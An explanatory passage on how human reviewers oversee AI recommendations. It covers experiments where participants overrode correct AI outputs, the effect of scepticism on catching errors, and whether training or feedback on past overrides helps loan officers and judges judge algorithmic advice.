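Participants had the rules on screen but needed some understanding of emissions reporting to apply them. Lacking that knowledge also led people to override the AI when it was right. In one table, only 21% accepted the AI's number, which was correct because of a technical distinction that few participants knew. A bonus gives people a reason to try harder but doesn't teach them that distinction.

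Among participants who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They also rejected more correct numbers, but their overall accuracy was still higher because most of the numbers were wrong. The same scepticism could lower accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time, so this result is not a good reason to hire sceptics.

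### Feedback and training

Training is a more natural remedy when reviewers don't know enough to recognise an error. However, the experiments with doctors in Pakistan and law students in Los Angeles provide little evidence about its effect, because all the participants were trained. To measure that effect, researchers would have to withhold or delay training for a random half of the reviewers.

Feedback after each case made bail predictions worse in Green and Chen's experiment, but it helped students recognise an assistant that was always wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people learned the right answer immediately after each review or question, and people and the AI together did better than either alone. Feedback may have contributed, but everyone received it, so there was no group without feedback to compare against.

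An employer could instead tell reviewers how many of their past overrides were right, which would make luck in single cases less misleading. Suppose a loan officer learns that only 15 of her last 40 overrides were right. If wrong approvals and wrong denials are equally bad, she has probably been lowering accuracy and should override less. But she can't tell from the total which overrides to give up, so by itself it would change how readily she overrides without making her better at recognizing the algorithm's errors.

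More detailed feedback could help reviewers catch more errors. For example, a court could show judges who are reluctant to release people without a telephone number how such people behaved when other judges released them. The court would need to pool cases from many judges, because one judge would usually make too few overrides of each kind to reveal a pattern.
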